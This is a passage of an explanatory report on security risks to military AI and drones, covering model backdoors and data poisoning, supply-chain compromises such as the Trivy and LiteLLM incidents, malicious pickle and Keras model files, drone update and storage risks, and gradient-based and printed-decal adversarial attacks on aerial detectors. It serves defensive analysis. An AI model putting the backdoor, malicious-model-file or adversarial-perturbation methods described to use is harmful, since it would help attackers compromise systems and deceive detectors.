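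No confirmed battlefield case appears in the evidence that Reese and colleagues or Hershkovitz present. Reese and colleagues state that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". Researchers also ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public stores and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Hershkovitz writes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which sounds like a contradiction, but the memorandum uses a broader definition. It illustrates the problem with four cases:

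- In 2016, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly changed its behaviour through their conversations with it.
- In 2023, researchers showed how attackers could manipulate Wikipedia and the image collection LAION.
- The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, placed manipulated content in open sources such as Wikipedia, where AI developers may collect it.
- A 2018 study showed that small changes to medical data could mislead a model that calculates doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

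Two of these are research demonstrations. The Tay and Pravda network cases were real manipulation, but neither involved a hidden trigger in a weapon.

The lack of a public case is weaker evidence that no attack has happened than it would be for ransomware, whose victims find out when their files stop opening. A backdoor is designed to go unnoticed, and an army that discovered one would have good reason to keep it secret. Reese and colleagues could only search models they could obtain, and military detectors are rarely in public stores. For now, there is strong laboratory evidence that backdoors work, but no public evidence that anyone has used one in combat.

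## Compromised software, hardware and outside suppliers

The firm that builds a drone's detector writes only a small part of it. The firm also downloads free code libraries, adapts a public model, buys graphics processors and edge devices, rents cloud servers, and pays other firms to label images or maintain its network. An attacker who cannot break into the firm can instead tamper with one of these products or services and wait for the firm to use it.

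Each compromised item can affect the drone in a different way. A library runs with the permissions of the engineer who installed it. If that engineer can open the training images and weights, malicious code in the library can copy them, edit the label files or steal the password for the server that sends out updates. Engineers also copy some libraries onto the drone to run the model, so any malicious code in those libraries ends up on the drone too. A downloaded model can bring a backdoor into the finished detector. An intruder who takes over the firm's cloud account may be able to replace the weights before anyone signs them. Labelling and maintenance contractors have genuine logins, so an intruder who steals one looks like an ordinary user. A flawed chip becomes part of the drone itself, and a software update may not be able to fix it.

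Most libraries depend on other libraries, which the firm never chose. Smith and Ingram describe how attackers exploited this in late 2022. The daily test version of PyTorch, a popular free library for training models, needed a component called torchtriton, which PyTorch's developers kept in their own package index. The attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public store for Python code. The standard installation program gave PyPI priority, so users received the attackers' package, which stole user names, system files and the contents of home directories. An outsider who learned the names of a defence firm's private packages could attack the firm in the same way.

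### Model files that run code when opened

A weights file should contain only numbers, but several common formats can also hold instructions. The best known is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file lists steps for rebuilding the saved object, which the computer carries out as it loads the file. A step can call almost any function on the computer, including one that downloads and starts another program. An engineer who downloads a vehicle detector just to measure its accuracy may therefore run an attacker's code before testing the first image.

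In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face that exploited pickle in this way. Others were still turning up a year later, despite new safeguards. Smith and Ingram put this down partly to a shortage of alternative formats and partly to developers who care more about a model's performance than its security.

Keras, another library, has a similar weakness. Its models can include Lambda layers, which are custom functions that a developer writes in Python and saves with the weights. Versions after 2.12 have a safe mode that blocks malicious Lambda layers. But to stay compatible with older models, Keras still uses the old, vulnerable code to load files saved in version 2.12 or earlier. An attacker can save a malicious model in the old format, so keeping Keras up to date is not enough to prevent the attack.

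PyTorch also has a setting called "weights_only", which is meant to stop files from running code when they are loaded. In April 2025 its developers disclosed a critical flaw, CVE-2025-32434. In version 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially made file could run code even with the setting on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw, but firms that relied on the setting were exposed until they updated. This is a problem for a defence programme that approves one version of its software and keeps it for a long time.

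Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, stores a model's weights without any executable instructions. The file starts with a short header that gives the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the rest is the numbers. To load it, a program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The program could still have a flaw, but an attacker can no longer simply write a command into the file and have it run. The format does not prevent backdoors, because poisoned weights are ordinary numbers. Some models also come with separate Python code that the user has to run, and changing the format of the weights does not make that code safe.

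Smith and Ingram recommend switching on safe loading, scanning models for malicious code and testing them on an isolated machine first. Isolation is probably the most useful of these because it limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. The machine should hold no passwords or secret images.

Some flaws in AI software let an attacker in while the model is running. LangChain, a library that connects language models to data and other programs, had a mathematics tool that ran text written by the model as Python code. Anyone who could get the model to write a command could run it on the computer.

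### From a stolen token to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free library that lets one program use language models from many companies. A computer that runs it often holds the access keys to all of those services. In March 2026 criminals published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. They had gained access to it by tampering with Trivy, a free program that checks software for security flaws.

The attack began in late February, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which maintains the Trivy scanner. The attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the system that automatically builds and tests Trivy to steal a privileged access token, which works like a password. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

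On 19 March the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a companion tool that many firms run automatically whenever they build software, so a firm that asked for an old, trusted version received malicious code. The attackers had copied the original authors' names, dates and comments to make the changes look old. The first half of the 204-line altered script stole passwords and keys, and the second half ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected.

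One of those users was LiteLLM. In *Security Townhall Updates*, its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain why the scanner could do so much damage there. They had not set their build system to use a specific version of Trivy, so it fetched a compromised one. Every stage of the build shared the same environment, so the scanner could read all the long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, although it needed none of them.

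At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, remote login keys and similar secrets. It sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. The public source code was clean, so a developer who read it before installing the package would not have found the malware.

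LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. The longer time fits the downloads better. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. If the malicious versions had been available for only 40 minutes, they would have had almost 3,000 downloads a minute, far more than all versions together usually have. Over 152 minutes the rate is:

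119,000 / 152 ≈ 780 downloads a minute

This is about 46 percent of the usual rate, and PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installations take the newest version. There are fewer victims than downloads, because an automated system may fetch the same package many times a day.

The attack was discovered by luck. Trend Micro explains that a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on much longer.

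### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, was the first organisation to officially acknowledge that the campaign had breached it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Mercor linked the breach to LiteLLM and said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

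What the thieves took is much less certain. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about these claims. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* notes that it is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, since investigators had linked the attack on LiteLLM to a different group, TeamPCP.

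Fortune mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret AI projects. Meta then paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to a WIRED report cited in Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*. The pause could have been a reasonable precaution, so it does not prove that anyone stole Meta's data.

A firm that labels military images is in much the same position as Mercor. If it had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM, a mistake at Aqua Security could have put the army's secret images at risk, even if the army had no contract with Aqua.

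Estimates of the total damage vary, partly because they count different things.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyPI | Over 119,000 downloads | The two malicious LiteLLM versions |
| Australian Federal Police | Over 1,000 organisations, over 500,000 stolen credentials, at least 300 gigabytes of data | The wider TeamPCP campaign |
| Hudson Rock, a security company | 2,488 corporate internet domains | A 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data |
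| CloudSEK, a security company | About 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build systems | Possible exposure, reconstructed afterwards |

CloudSEK cautions that its figures need independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that 95 percent of the affected organisations were exposed during five days of collection, before the malicious LiteLLM packages appeared. The attack on LiteLLM also came five days after the tampering with the Trivy scanner. If SOCRadar is right, most of the damage attributed to LiteLLM may have come from the compromise of Trivy.

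The evidence against TeamPCP is fairly good, but no court has tested it. A comment in the malware contained the group's name. Aqua Security notes that somebody else could have put it there, but considers the attribution plausible because the methods match the group's earlier tools. On 26 August, police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of belonging to the group (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*, 2026). The men face 14 charges between them.

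Australian police called the group a "highly organised syndicate", according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido disagrees. Help Net Security reports that he wrote that the group was neither a state actor nor an organised crime group, and was "not especially sophisticated" but quick to use techniques that others had published.

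The criminals do not seem to have targeted AI in particular. Trend Micro concluded that the campaign reached LiteLLM only because it spread through tools that developers share. None of these accounts describes a stolen or altered military model. But the stolen credentials may include one that opens a defence firm's training server, and the thieves could sell that credential through an access broker.

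### The October attack and the limits of signatures

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the company moved releases to a private code repository, signed its software images and allowed only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, to publish. On 21 October, an unidentified attacker still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, in signed packages.

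This attack also began with a key that somebody forgot to cancel. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), staff noticed and removed the file but left the key working. In October, the attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories.

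Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) describes how the attacker then used one engineer's account to change and start the release process, a second engineer's to approve the release, and a third's to delete the records. LiteLLM had required a second person's approval, but this gave no protection because the attacker controlled both people's accounts. The company had also temporarily widened its release permissions that week so that two engineers could send out fixes every day.

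The altered process took its code from a repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". LiteLLM's own system then built the malicious package and gave it a valid signature, so customers who checked only the signature would have accepted it. The build record for one of the images named the false repository, and a customer who compared that name with the correct one could have rejected the image.

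The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, when Martin reported on the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

### Counterfeit parts, altered chips and foreign components

Counterfeit electronics are a proven problem for armed forces, though mainly because of fraud rather than sabotage. In 2012 a US Senate inquiry reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeiting in the defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Many were old chips that sellers had cleaned up and relabelled as new. If such a chip fails in a drone's flight controller, the drone may still crash.

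The best evidence on deliberately altered chips comes from laboratories. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan had a processor manufactured with a tiny extra circuit that stored a little electric charge each time a certain rare event occurred. When a program caused the event often enough in quick succession, the circuit gave that program full control of the processor. Ordinary testing would hardly ever trigger the circuit. An attacker would need access to the factory or the chip's design, which states could get but very few others could.

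Claims about real attacks of this kind are harder to support. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added spy chips to server boards made by the US company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly shown one of the chips.

States have tampered with finished equipment, however. In September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah members exploded in Lebanon because Israel had hidden explosives in them before delivery. Pagers contain no AI, but anyone who can put explosives into a shipment of pagers could also put altered firmware into a shipment of edge devices, and the buyer would be less likely to find it.

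Military drones often contain foreign components. Ukraine, for example, has relied heavily on Chinese motors, batteries, cameras and flight controllers. The usual fear is that such a part has a hidden function, such as a radio module that reveals the drone's position. The potential harm depends on the part. A simple motor can fail but has no access to the model, while the edge device holds the weights and receives every image, so a malicious one could leak or change the weights or the images.

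A supplier can also do harm by refusing to deliver. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, which then had to limit customers to one battery per drone. Such disruption has clearly happened, while there is much less evidence of hidden functions in drone parts. Testing samples and buying from authorised distributors help against relabelled chips, but they do not protect against an embargo and are unlikely to reveal a circuit as small as the one from Michigan.

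### Bills of materials and dependency checks

A software bill of materials lists every component in a piece of software, ideally with its version, supplier and digital fingerprint. It is mainly useful after an attack. When PyPI reported that LiteLLM 1.82.7 was malicious, a firm with complete lists could have searched them for that version in minutes. Firms without such lists had to check their computers and build systems one by one, and LiteLLM published scripts to help.

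The two main formats for these lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An entry for the drone's detector could name the public model it started from, the image collections used in training and the firm that labelled them. If the army later learned that an intruder had been inside that firm, it could search the lists for every detector trained on the firm's labels.

A buyer cannot tell from a list of components whether one of them is malicious. Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM would have looked like any other entry until somebody reported it. Likewise, an entry for training data can record who labelled an image but not whether the label is right. The list can also leave out the tools used to make the product. Trivy was part of LiteLLM's build system, so a complete list of the library's own contents might not have included it.

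Developers can prevent some attacks by fixing, or "pinning", the exact version of each component. PyPI recommends lock files, which record a fingerprint for every package and reject anything that does not match. Customers who used LiteLLM's official software image in March were unaffected because its developers had pinned its components. Version numbers alone are too weak because they can be redirected to different code, as happened with the 76 labels, and Aqua Security advises pinning to the fingerprint of the code itself. Pinning does not help a firm that has pinned a malicious version, and it keeps known flaws in place until somebody updates the pinned versions.

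Developers can also set the installation program to ignore any package released less than, for instance, three days ago. This would have blocked both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were gone from PyPI within hours. PyPI warns that the delay also holds back urgent repairs, so firms need a way to let those through. The method also depends on other people installing the package early and noticing a problem. It would probably miss malware that stayed inactive for its first week, or a malicious package made for a single defence firm, because that package would have no earlier users.

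### Audits and continuous checking

Armed forces also rely on certificates and audits of their suppliers. An auditor can find problems that scanners don't detect, such as a contractor who never cancels former employees' accounts. But an audit only covers the supplier's condition on the day of the visit. Hannan-Jones (2026), in *Trust in code*, objects that proof of security from three months ago has little value if the software may have changed ten times since. At that rate, the software would change about 40 times between annual audits.

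Hannan-Jones, a British security consultant, wants continuous verification instead. Suppliers would have to prove at any moment where each component came from, whether it had changed and who had authorised the change. This would apply to every update and every retraining of a model. Automated checks would monitor the build system, its components and access to it, and defence contracts would require bills of materials as standard. She also wants main contractors to check their own suppliers rather than just pass the requirements on to them, because an armed force often cannot see the smaller firms further down the supply chain.

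Her argument rests mainly on her own experience, including programmes that stalled because nobody could find out where a component already in the system had come from. As a consultant, she may benefit if armed forces follow her advice. Still, the two LiteLLM attacks support her main point. Each malicious release was available for less than three hours, so a yearly inspection would almost certainly have missed both.

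The same attacks also expose weaknesses in her proposal. Trivy was an automated security check, and the attackers reached LiteLLM because Trivy ran where it could read the publishing passwords. Each added checking tool is another program an attacker can tamper with, so each should run in isolation and without access to secrets it doesn't need. Dholakia and Jaff adopted this remedy after March, along with credentials that expire quickly.

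Proof of authorisation also fails when the attacker has an authorised person's login. In October the release came from the right system with the required approval, and only the name of the source repository was wrong. Continuous checking therefore works best when it compares several independent facts and when the people who make releases cannot delete its records.

Continuous checking is harder for models than for ordinary software, because nobody can review retrained weights line by line the way they can review the code of a patched software library. Records can show who retrained a detector and on which images, but the army still has to test what the new version does.

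## Drones and weapons in depots: updates, keys and tampering

Continuous checking stops when a drone goes into storage because its computer has no power. The drone becomes less secure while it is stored, and eventually someone has to open the crate and connect a computer to it.

### What changes while a drone is switched off

A drone's software stays the same in storage, while researchers and attackers keep finding flaws in operating systems, image libraries and radio software. Every published flaw helps attackers target unpatched drones. If four serious flaws are found in a drone's software each year, a drone stored for three years has about 12 unpatched serious flaws when a unit unpacks it.

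A drone uses digital keys to recognise its ground station and to check who made an update. Owners usually give the certificates that authenticate these keys an expiry date, so that a stolen key does not work forever. If the certificates expire while the drone is in storage, it may reject a genuine update or refuse to connect to its ground station, and a technician in a hurry may then switch the check off. If the owner cancels a stolen key before its certificate expires, a drone in storage does not receive the cancellation, so it would still accept an update that the thief had signed.

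The model becomes less accurate as the enemy changes its equipment, even if nobody alters the file. In the earlier example, a net over a tank cut the detector's success rate from 90 to 35 percent. If the enemy covers four in ten of its tanks with that net, the overall rate falls to 68 percent.

Depot staff also test motors, charge batteries and connect maintenance laptops to the drones. One laptop may be used on hundreds of drones in a year, so malware on it could reach weapons that have never been on a network.

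### One update, from the developer to the flight controller

Suppose an army has 500 reconnaissance drones in a depot. The developer has retrained the detector and fixed several flaws. The update contains new weights for the edge device and new firmware for the flight controller, the separate small computer that keeps the drone stable in the air.

| Step | Where tampering could enter | Which check should catch it |
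| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer builds and signs the update | An intruder changes the code or weights before signing | The army's own tests, because the signature will be valid |
| The developer's server sends it to the army's server | An intruder replaces the update or adds a false one | The signature, and a comparison with the list of planned releases |
| The army tries it on a few drones and approves it | An intruder swaps the file after the tests | A second signature, which the army adds to the version it tested |
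| A technician copies it to a maintenance laptop | Malware on the laptop alters the file | A signature check on the drone itself |
| The drone installs the weights and firmware | Somebody with physical access loads a different file through a service port | Secure start-up, which checks the files whenever the drone is switched on |
| The drone goes back into its crate | Somebody opens the crate and changes a part or a memory card | Numbered seals, and inspection before issue |

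The drone has to check the signature itself. If only the laptop does so, malware on the laptop can report a successful check and install something else. The drone also has to reject old versions, because an attacker could try to install a correctly signed update from two years ago that has well-known flaws. Engineers usually prevent this with a counter in the chip that can only go up. But the counter also stops a unit from going back to the old version if the new one is faulty.

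### The false update at Quantum Systems

In 2026 unknown hackers broke into the network of Quantum Systems, a company based near Munich, and put malicious code on its update server, according to Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026), which cites the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Quantum Systems makes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that both Ukraine and the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, use. The hackers disguised the code as an update for QBase, the program crews use to plan the Vector's flights. The code spread to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers but did not reach the drones.

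Inspectors caught the false update by noticing that nobody had scheduled it, according to RMF24's *Flota niemieckiej armii była uziemiona. Cyberatak na producenta dronów* (2026). More patient attackers might have waited for a real release and altered it. It is unclear from these accounts whether the false update had a valid signature, or what it would have done if a crew had installed it.

The Bundeswehr then temporarily grounded all its Quantum Systems drones. UNN's *Drone manufacturer Quantum Systems, which supplies Ukraine, suffered a cyberattack* (2026) attributes this account to *Der Spiegel* and two unnamed *Financial Times* sources, and reports that Germany's defence ministry declined to comment. The attack also kept the company out of recent military exercises, according to Babel's *FT*, a summary of the *Financial Times* story. Quantum Systems said it had contained the threat and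 that its drones posed no risk to their users.

Both accounts can be true, since the drones may have been safe throughout but the Bundeswehr could not know that until somebody had checked. An attacker who wants to ground an enemy's drones for a week may therefore only need to plant a false update and let the enemy find it.

*Cyberattack hits German drone manufacturer supplying Ukraine in late October, company confirms* (The Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that Quantum Systems blamed "hostile actors" without saying whether Russia was involved. Russia has an obvious motive, and RMF24 reports that investigators blamed its military intelligence service for a false update to Ukrainian accounting software that infected computers in at least 65 countries in 2017. The motive and the earlier accusation are reasons to suspect Russia but are not evidence about this attack.

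### The attack on Russia's "1001" firmware

In July 2025 hackers disrupted a service that prepares civilian drones for Russian troops. The volunteer group Russian Hackers for the Front makes "1001", a modified firmware for drones from the Chinese manufacturer DJI. The firmware removes limits on height and distance, lets the drone fly without GPS, and switches off the signal that detection equipment uses to identify it. An army could send out an AI detector's weights through a similar service, although the firmware itself is not an AI model.

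The group does not publish its firmware. It sends new versions from its servers to special laptops, which it calls terminals, and staff at service centres use them to install the firmware. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, thinks the purpose is to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians. This also meant that an attacker who got into the servers could stop the whole network.

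The group said on Telegram that the hackers did this, displayed a false message on the terminals and then turned the servers off. As a precaution, the group told service centres to disconnect their terminals, so the centres temporarily could not install the firmware on more drones.

It is less certain whether the hackers altered the firmware. The developers first called the risk of malicious code "extremely low", according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. They later said they had found no changes in the firmware installed during the week before the attack. Nobody else has confirmed this, and the developers have good reason to reassure their users. A check of one week would also miss anything an intruder had changed earlier.

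Estimates of the military effect depend on the same group's figures. It claimed to have converted 100,000 drones in August 2024 and 200,000 in March 2025, and its service centres claimed 250,000 by the end of May. Shakirov calculates from these figures that a pause would delay 500 to 560 drones a day. At that rate a ten-day stoppage would delay more than 5,000 drones, but The Record later described the disruption as brief. The military analyst Sam Bendett has questioned the group's totals and considers them impossible to verify.

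Nobody had claimed the attack when Shakirov wrote. He thought Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR) was a reasonable guess, partly because of an earlier attack. In February 2024, HUR and the volunteer IT Army of Ukraine both claimed an attack on COS Project, another Russian group that makes firmware for drone controllers. Users could not update their controllers while that attack lasted.

### Claims about Gaskar and other drone makers

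Later in July 2025, HUR and two hacker groups, BO Team and the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, claimed an attack on Gaskar Group, a Russian drone manufacturer. They said they had taken design documents, source code and staff records, destroyed the company's data and disabled its production software. According to the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance, "thousands of drones won't be reaching the front lines anytime soon".

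Gaskar told a Russian news channel that it had faced "an attempted attack" and that its facilities had not stopped working. The Record could not verify the Ukrainian claims (*Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier*, 2025). The hackers published samples, including what they said were scans of employees' passports. If the samples are genuine, somebody got into at least part of the network, but the samples do not show that production stopped.

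Ukrinform's *Ukrainian hackers paralyze operations of major Russian drone manufacturer* says the hackers gained access to more than 47 terabytes of technical data and destroyed everything on the servers, including 10 terabytes of backups. The hackers may have kept only part of the data they accessed, since copying 47 terabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than four days.

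Stolen source code helps an enemy find flaws in drones that have already left the factory, including those in storage. The manufacturer may not know which flaws the enemy has found, and even after it develops a fix, a stored drone remains vulnerable until someone unpacks it and installs the update.

Both sides have made or faced similar accusations in 2026:

- In June, Black Spark, which describes itself as a resistance movement inside Russia, claimed to have got into the plant in the Alabuga economic zone that makes Shahed attack drones and to have taken data from its servers, as Костенко (2026), in *Учасники повстанського руху на території РФ викрали дані із виробництва "Шахедів"*, reports. This is a claim by a party to the conflict.
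- Anthropic reported that hackers with suspected links to Russia's foreign intelligence service had used its Claude models against more than 20 organisations in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Фокус's *Росіяни використали ШІ Claude для кібератаки та навчання дронів* (2026), they stole the complete software development kit for a combat drone's machine-vision system and tried to work out how the product was built.
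- Since February, attackers have sent Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies emails with what looks like a manual for setting up drones from the company Besomar. Opening it installs three malicious programs, according to 24 Канал's *Хакери атакують ланцюг поставок дронів для України* (2026). The article blames Russian intelligence, mainly because of who the targets are.

The theft that Anthropic describes is the most relevant to military AI because the hackers wanted the part of the drone that recognises targets. Anthropic is not a party to the war, but outsiders cannot check its account of the theft or of the espionage campaign it reported in 2025. The false Besomar manual is a more direct danger to depots, because a technician who prepares drones for issue would have reason to open it, perhaps on the laptop that installs the drones' updates.

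### What American auditors found

In 2018, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the cyber security of American weapons. Defense Daily's *GAO Warns Of Cyber Security Vulnerabilities In Weapon Systems* gives the report's subtitle as "DoD Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Vulnerabilities".

The report drew on the Defense Department's own tests of weapons under development. According to HSToday's summary, testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed. This was partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Some programme officials still believed their systems were secure and dismissed certain results as unrealistic. GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the department had not tested every programme and its tests did not cover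 the full range of threats.

These findings are eight years old and do not show how secure today's weapons are. But the weapons tested were in development at the time, and some may since have entered service or storage. Any that have not been updated could still have the flaws the testers exploited.

GAO (2021) found that the US Department of Defense was doing more cyber testing. But some of the contracts GAO reviewed had no cybersecurity requirements at award, and officials added only vague ones later. Contractors have to deliver only what the contract says, so there may be nobody with a duty to supply security fixes for a stored drone in its fifth year.

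GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) finds that the department still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget. Such delays can add to the ageing problem, because software may already be years old when the weapon reaches the depot.

### How often to update

Every update closes known flaws but gives an attacker another chance to slip something in. Leaving a drone sealed removes that chance and lets the flaws pile up. A simple formula shows how the two risks balance. If *T* is the time between updates in years, the yearly risk *R* is roughly:

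*R* = *q*/*T* + *hλT*/2

Here *q* is the chance that an update carries something malicious, *λ* is the number of serious flaws found each year, and *h* is the chance that an attacker uses a given open flaw within a year. The number of open flaws grows from zero to *λT* between updates, so it averages *λT*/2. The risk is lowest when:

*T* = √(2*q*/(*hλ*))

With invented values of 0.1 percent for *q*, four flaws a year for *λ* and 0.5 percent for *h*, the best interval is just under four months. An attacker has far fewer ways to use a flaw in a drone that is sealed in a crate. If that makes *h* 100 times smaller, the best interval is ten times longer, or a little over three years.

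This suggests that an army should update drones in use often and leave sealed ones alone until shortly before it issues them. But in a crisis, every unit wants its drones at once. A depot that has postponed 5,000 updates may have to do them all in a few days, with little time for checks and at a time when an enemy has strong reason to interfere. Updating a tenth of the stock at a time, in rotation, would keep some drones ready and give the staff practice.

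The formula also gives every failure the same weight. An attacker usually has to exploit a flaw one drone at a time, but a malicious update can affect the whole fleet. This is a reason to release updates in stages, even urgent ones, starting with a few drones.

### Which checks suit thousands of cheap drones

Signed updates work well for large numbers of drones and weapons, because one signature covers every copy of a file. Managing the signing keys is harder. An army that buys 20 types of drone from 20 small firms depends on each firm to guard its own key carefully.

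Secure start-up checks the software each time the drone is switched on. A small program permanently fixed in the chip at the factory checks the signature on the next program, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the detector's weights. Each drone does this itself in seconds, so the method is practical even for a large stock. But the chip has to support it, and the cheapest flight controllers may not. A determined owner can sometimes get round a manufacturer's restrictions, as the "1001" developers did with DJI's drones. A mistake with the keys could also leave a whole stock of drones unable to start.

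Inspection before issue can find things that software checks miss, such as a broken seal or an extra circuit board. If a technician needs 20 minutes to check the seals, read out the files' fingerprints and run some reference images, inspecting 5,000 drones takes about 1,670 hours, or a month's work for ten technicians. An army can do this more easily for a few hundred expensive missiles than for thousands of drones that may last only a few flights.

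Testing a random sample of drones saves most of this labour. If *p* is the share of the stock that somebody has altered, the formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, also gives the approximate chance that a sample of *n* drones includes an altered one. A sample of 60 from a stock of 5,000 has a 95 percent chance of including an altered drone if 250 are affected, but only about a 6 percent chance if an insider has altered five. Sampling is therefore good for finding a bad update, which affects every drone that received it, but poor for finding sabotage of a few drones. Picking an altered drone also helps only if the test reveals the change. Comparing fingerprints with a trusted record would expose a swapped file, but it would miss a backdoor that the developer had unknowingly signed, even if all 60 drones had it.

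## Attacks on AI in drones and sensors on the battlefield

Once a drone is in the air, an enemy can attack it without access to the depot or the developer's network. The enemy can change what the camera sees, jam or fake the radio signals the drone depends on, or pick up the drone after it comes down. It can also combine these methods, for instance by jamming the pilot's link so that the drone has to rely on a model the enemy can fool with paint.

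### How tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why small changes to a picture can reverse a model's answer. Suppose a simple detector takes a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels as 10,000 inputs, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Like the linear model described earlier, it multiplies each input by a weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score *s*.

The detector reports a tank if the score is above zero. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.02, or about five of the 256 shades in an ordinary digital image, which most people would not notice. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one, so every change lowers the score. If the weights average 0.01 in size, the score shifts by:

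Δ*s* = 0.02 × Σ|*w*ᵢ| = 0.02 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 2

A tank that scored 1 now scores −1, and the detector reports nothing.

An attacker's advantage comes from knowing which way to change each pixel, because random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.01 in size, random changes typically shift the score by about 0.02 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth as much as the attacker's. Ordinary camera noise therefore rarely fools a detector.

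A real detector is not linear, but for very small changes it behaves almost as if it were. The gradient then takes the place of the weights:

*x*′ = *x* + 0.02 × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*)

Here *L* is the detector's error, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel. Attackers usually take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

### Why a printed pattern is harder to make work

An enemy without access to the drone's computer has to change the physical scene rather than the image data. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a roof decal meant to hide a vehicle from a drone overhead, and accounted for the main obstacles in the design.

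One obstacle is the printer. The researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the printed versions were about 46 percent less vivid on average. Distance is another. The decal was two metres wide, and each pixel in their simulated drone pictures covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so the decal was only about 36 pixels across. The pattern itself had 256 dots across, which means that each pixel had to cover:

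256 × 0.056 / 2.0 ≈ 7.2 dots

The camera blurs those dots together and loses fine detail. The attacker now controls about 1,300 inputs, compared with 10,000 in the linear example, but the changes can be much larger because a decal does not have to be invisible.

Viewing angle and light also affect how a pattern looks. From 70 degrees off the vertical, a flat roof looks only about a third as deep as it does from directly above, and sun and shade alter its colours. Designers usually test a pattern by computer under many random conditions and adjust it to improve the average result. The resulting pattern works moderately well in many conditions instead of very well in one.

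The enemy may not know which model the drone runs. Shrestha and colleagues used the weights of two models to design the decal and then tested it on 11. Because sticking anything on a roof can confuse a model, they subtracted the success rate of an ordinary decal of the same size from each result. In simulation, the version in printable colours added 60 percentage points to the failure rate of one model that labels every pixel, but less than two points to that of another. Neither version of the decal added more than 2.6 points against the four models that draw boxes, as a reconnaissance drone's detector does, even though the design had used the weights of one of those four.

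### Physical tests on models and real cars

Shrestha and colleagues then stuck small printed decals on die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without its decal from the same position. A scale model photographed from proportionally closer fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would, so the researchers did not need an aircraft. None of the decals worked. After no successes in *n* attempts, the highest success rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level is:

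*p*_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The researchers report an upper limit of 13.3 percent on the decal's success rate, which corresponds to 21 attempts with no successes. Their simulation had given a rate of 12.1 percent, so the test cannot distinguish a useless decal from one that works as well as simulated. A highly effective decal is very unlikely, though, because one that worked a quarter of the time would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

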